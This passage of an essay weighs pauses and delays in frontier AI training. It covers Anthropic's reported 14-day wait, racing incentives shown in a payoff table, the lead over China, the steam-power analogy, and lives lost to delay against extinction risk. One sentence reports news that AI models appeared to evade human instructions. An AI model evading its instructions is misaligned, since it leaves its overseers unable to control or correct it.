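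The waiting period Amodei proposes for all companies resembles such a limit, because a government agency could lengthen it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers Anthropic's 14-day version a small first step. But a fixed wait allows more progress when research speeds up. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continues, an agency would have to double the wait to keep the same time for each unit of progress. Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

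What people have learned so far by building more capable models offers some support to both sides. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that a well-known 2023 call for a six-month pause seemed premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. By November, ABC News reported growing pressure to slow down after AI models had appeared to evade human instructions.

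### Waiting alone and waiting together

None of these models includes a rival who might take the opportunity while a careful company waits. Suppose two companies want Traeger's project, only one can have it, and waiting again reveals the return. If both move at the same time, each has an even chance of getting it. The table shows what one company can expect.

| | The other acts now | The other waits |
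|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.675 |

Each company does better by acting now, whatever the other does. Both therefore act now and expect 0.5 each, although each would expect 0.675 if both waited. A rule that makes both wait raises each company's expected value by 35 per cent, before counting any benefit to the public. The rule is worth less if a third company that it does not cover might take the project in the meantime.

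*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes the same problem. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down.

A safety-minded company may also worry about who would take its place. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post imagines an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic moves fast, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Suppose going slowly would raise Anthropic's figure to 90 per cent. Slowing down unilaterally would then improve the odds only if the chance of losing the lead was below one third. If a rule also slowed the rival and made it safer, Anthropic could accept a higher chance of losing the lead.

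Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is therefore a real concession to American rivals but keeps most of the lead over China. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes.

A US law could stop American companies from overtaking one another during a wait, but it would not bind Chinese developers. On Lifland's estimates, a 60- to 90-day wait after every model would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese progress continued at the same pace, the delay would use up between 30 and 80 per cent of the American lead. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so probably requires an international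 agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China, but he does not support a pause.

### The industrial revolution and the cost of delay

A common objection to such caution is that it would have delayed the industrial revolution. In 1780 nobody knew what steam power would do to workers, cities or the climate, and much of the change would be hard to reverse. If Britain had waited for better information, several generations might have stayed poor for longer.

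But waiting would not have been worthwhile under the two-period model. People could learn little about factories by leaving them unbuilt, and the damage to the climate took more than a century to become clear. In Traeger's example, waiting 100 years for the answer is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below about 0.4 per cent a year. Industry also spread one mine and one mill at a time, so engineers could learn from a boiler explosion without risking the whole economy.

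Hindsight also makes the objection look stronger than it is. We know that industrialisation eventually made most people richer, but nobody in 1780 could be sure it would, and much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal is still in the air. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1872 that the rapid progress of machines should be "jealously watched, and checked while we can still check it". Butler also proposed destroying the most advanced machines, which would have sacrificed far more than a limit that rose as people learned more.

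People can learn from an accident only if they survive it and can still change what they do. The comparison with steam therefore doesn't hold if the first serious failure of an AI system could prevent either. This is a reason to rely less on learning by doing for the most dangerous capabilities, even if it works well for ordinary uses of AI.

Delay also leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so as a rough calculation, if AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone alive, roughly 8 billion people, by more than 0.075 percentage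 points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would need to lower that chance by about 0.4 points.

The calculation ignores future generations and every benefit of AI except longer lives. It also doesn't show whether a year's delay would make AI safer, which depends on what people do with the time. For Anthropic's delay, the required reduction in risk is much smaller. If the delay postpones both the benefits and the dangers of AI by three days, and AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, about 49,000 people would die whom AI would have saved. To make up for that, six weeks of work on security and alignment would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by about six in a million.
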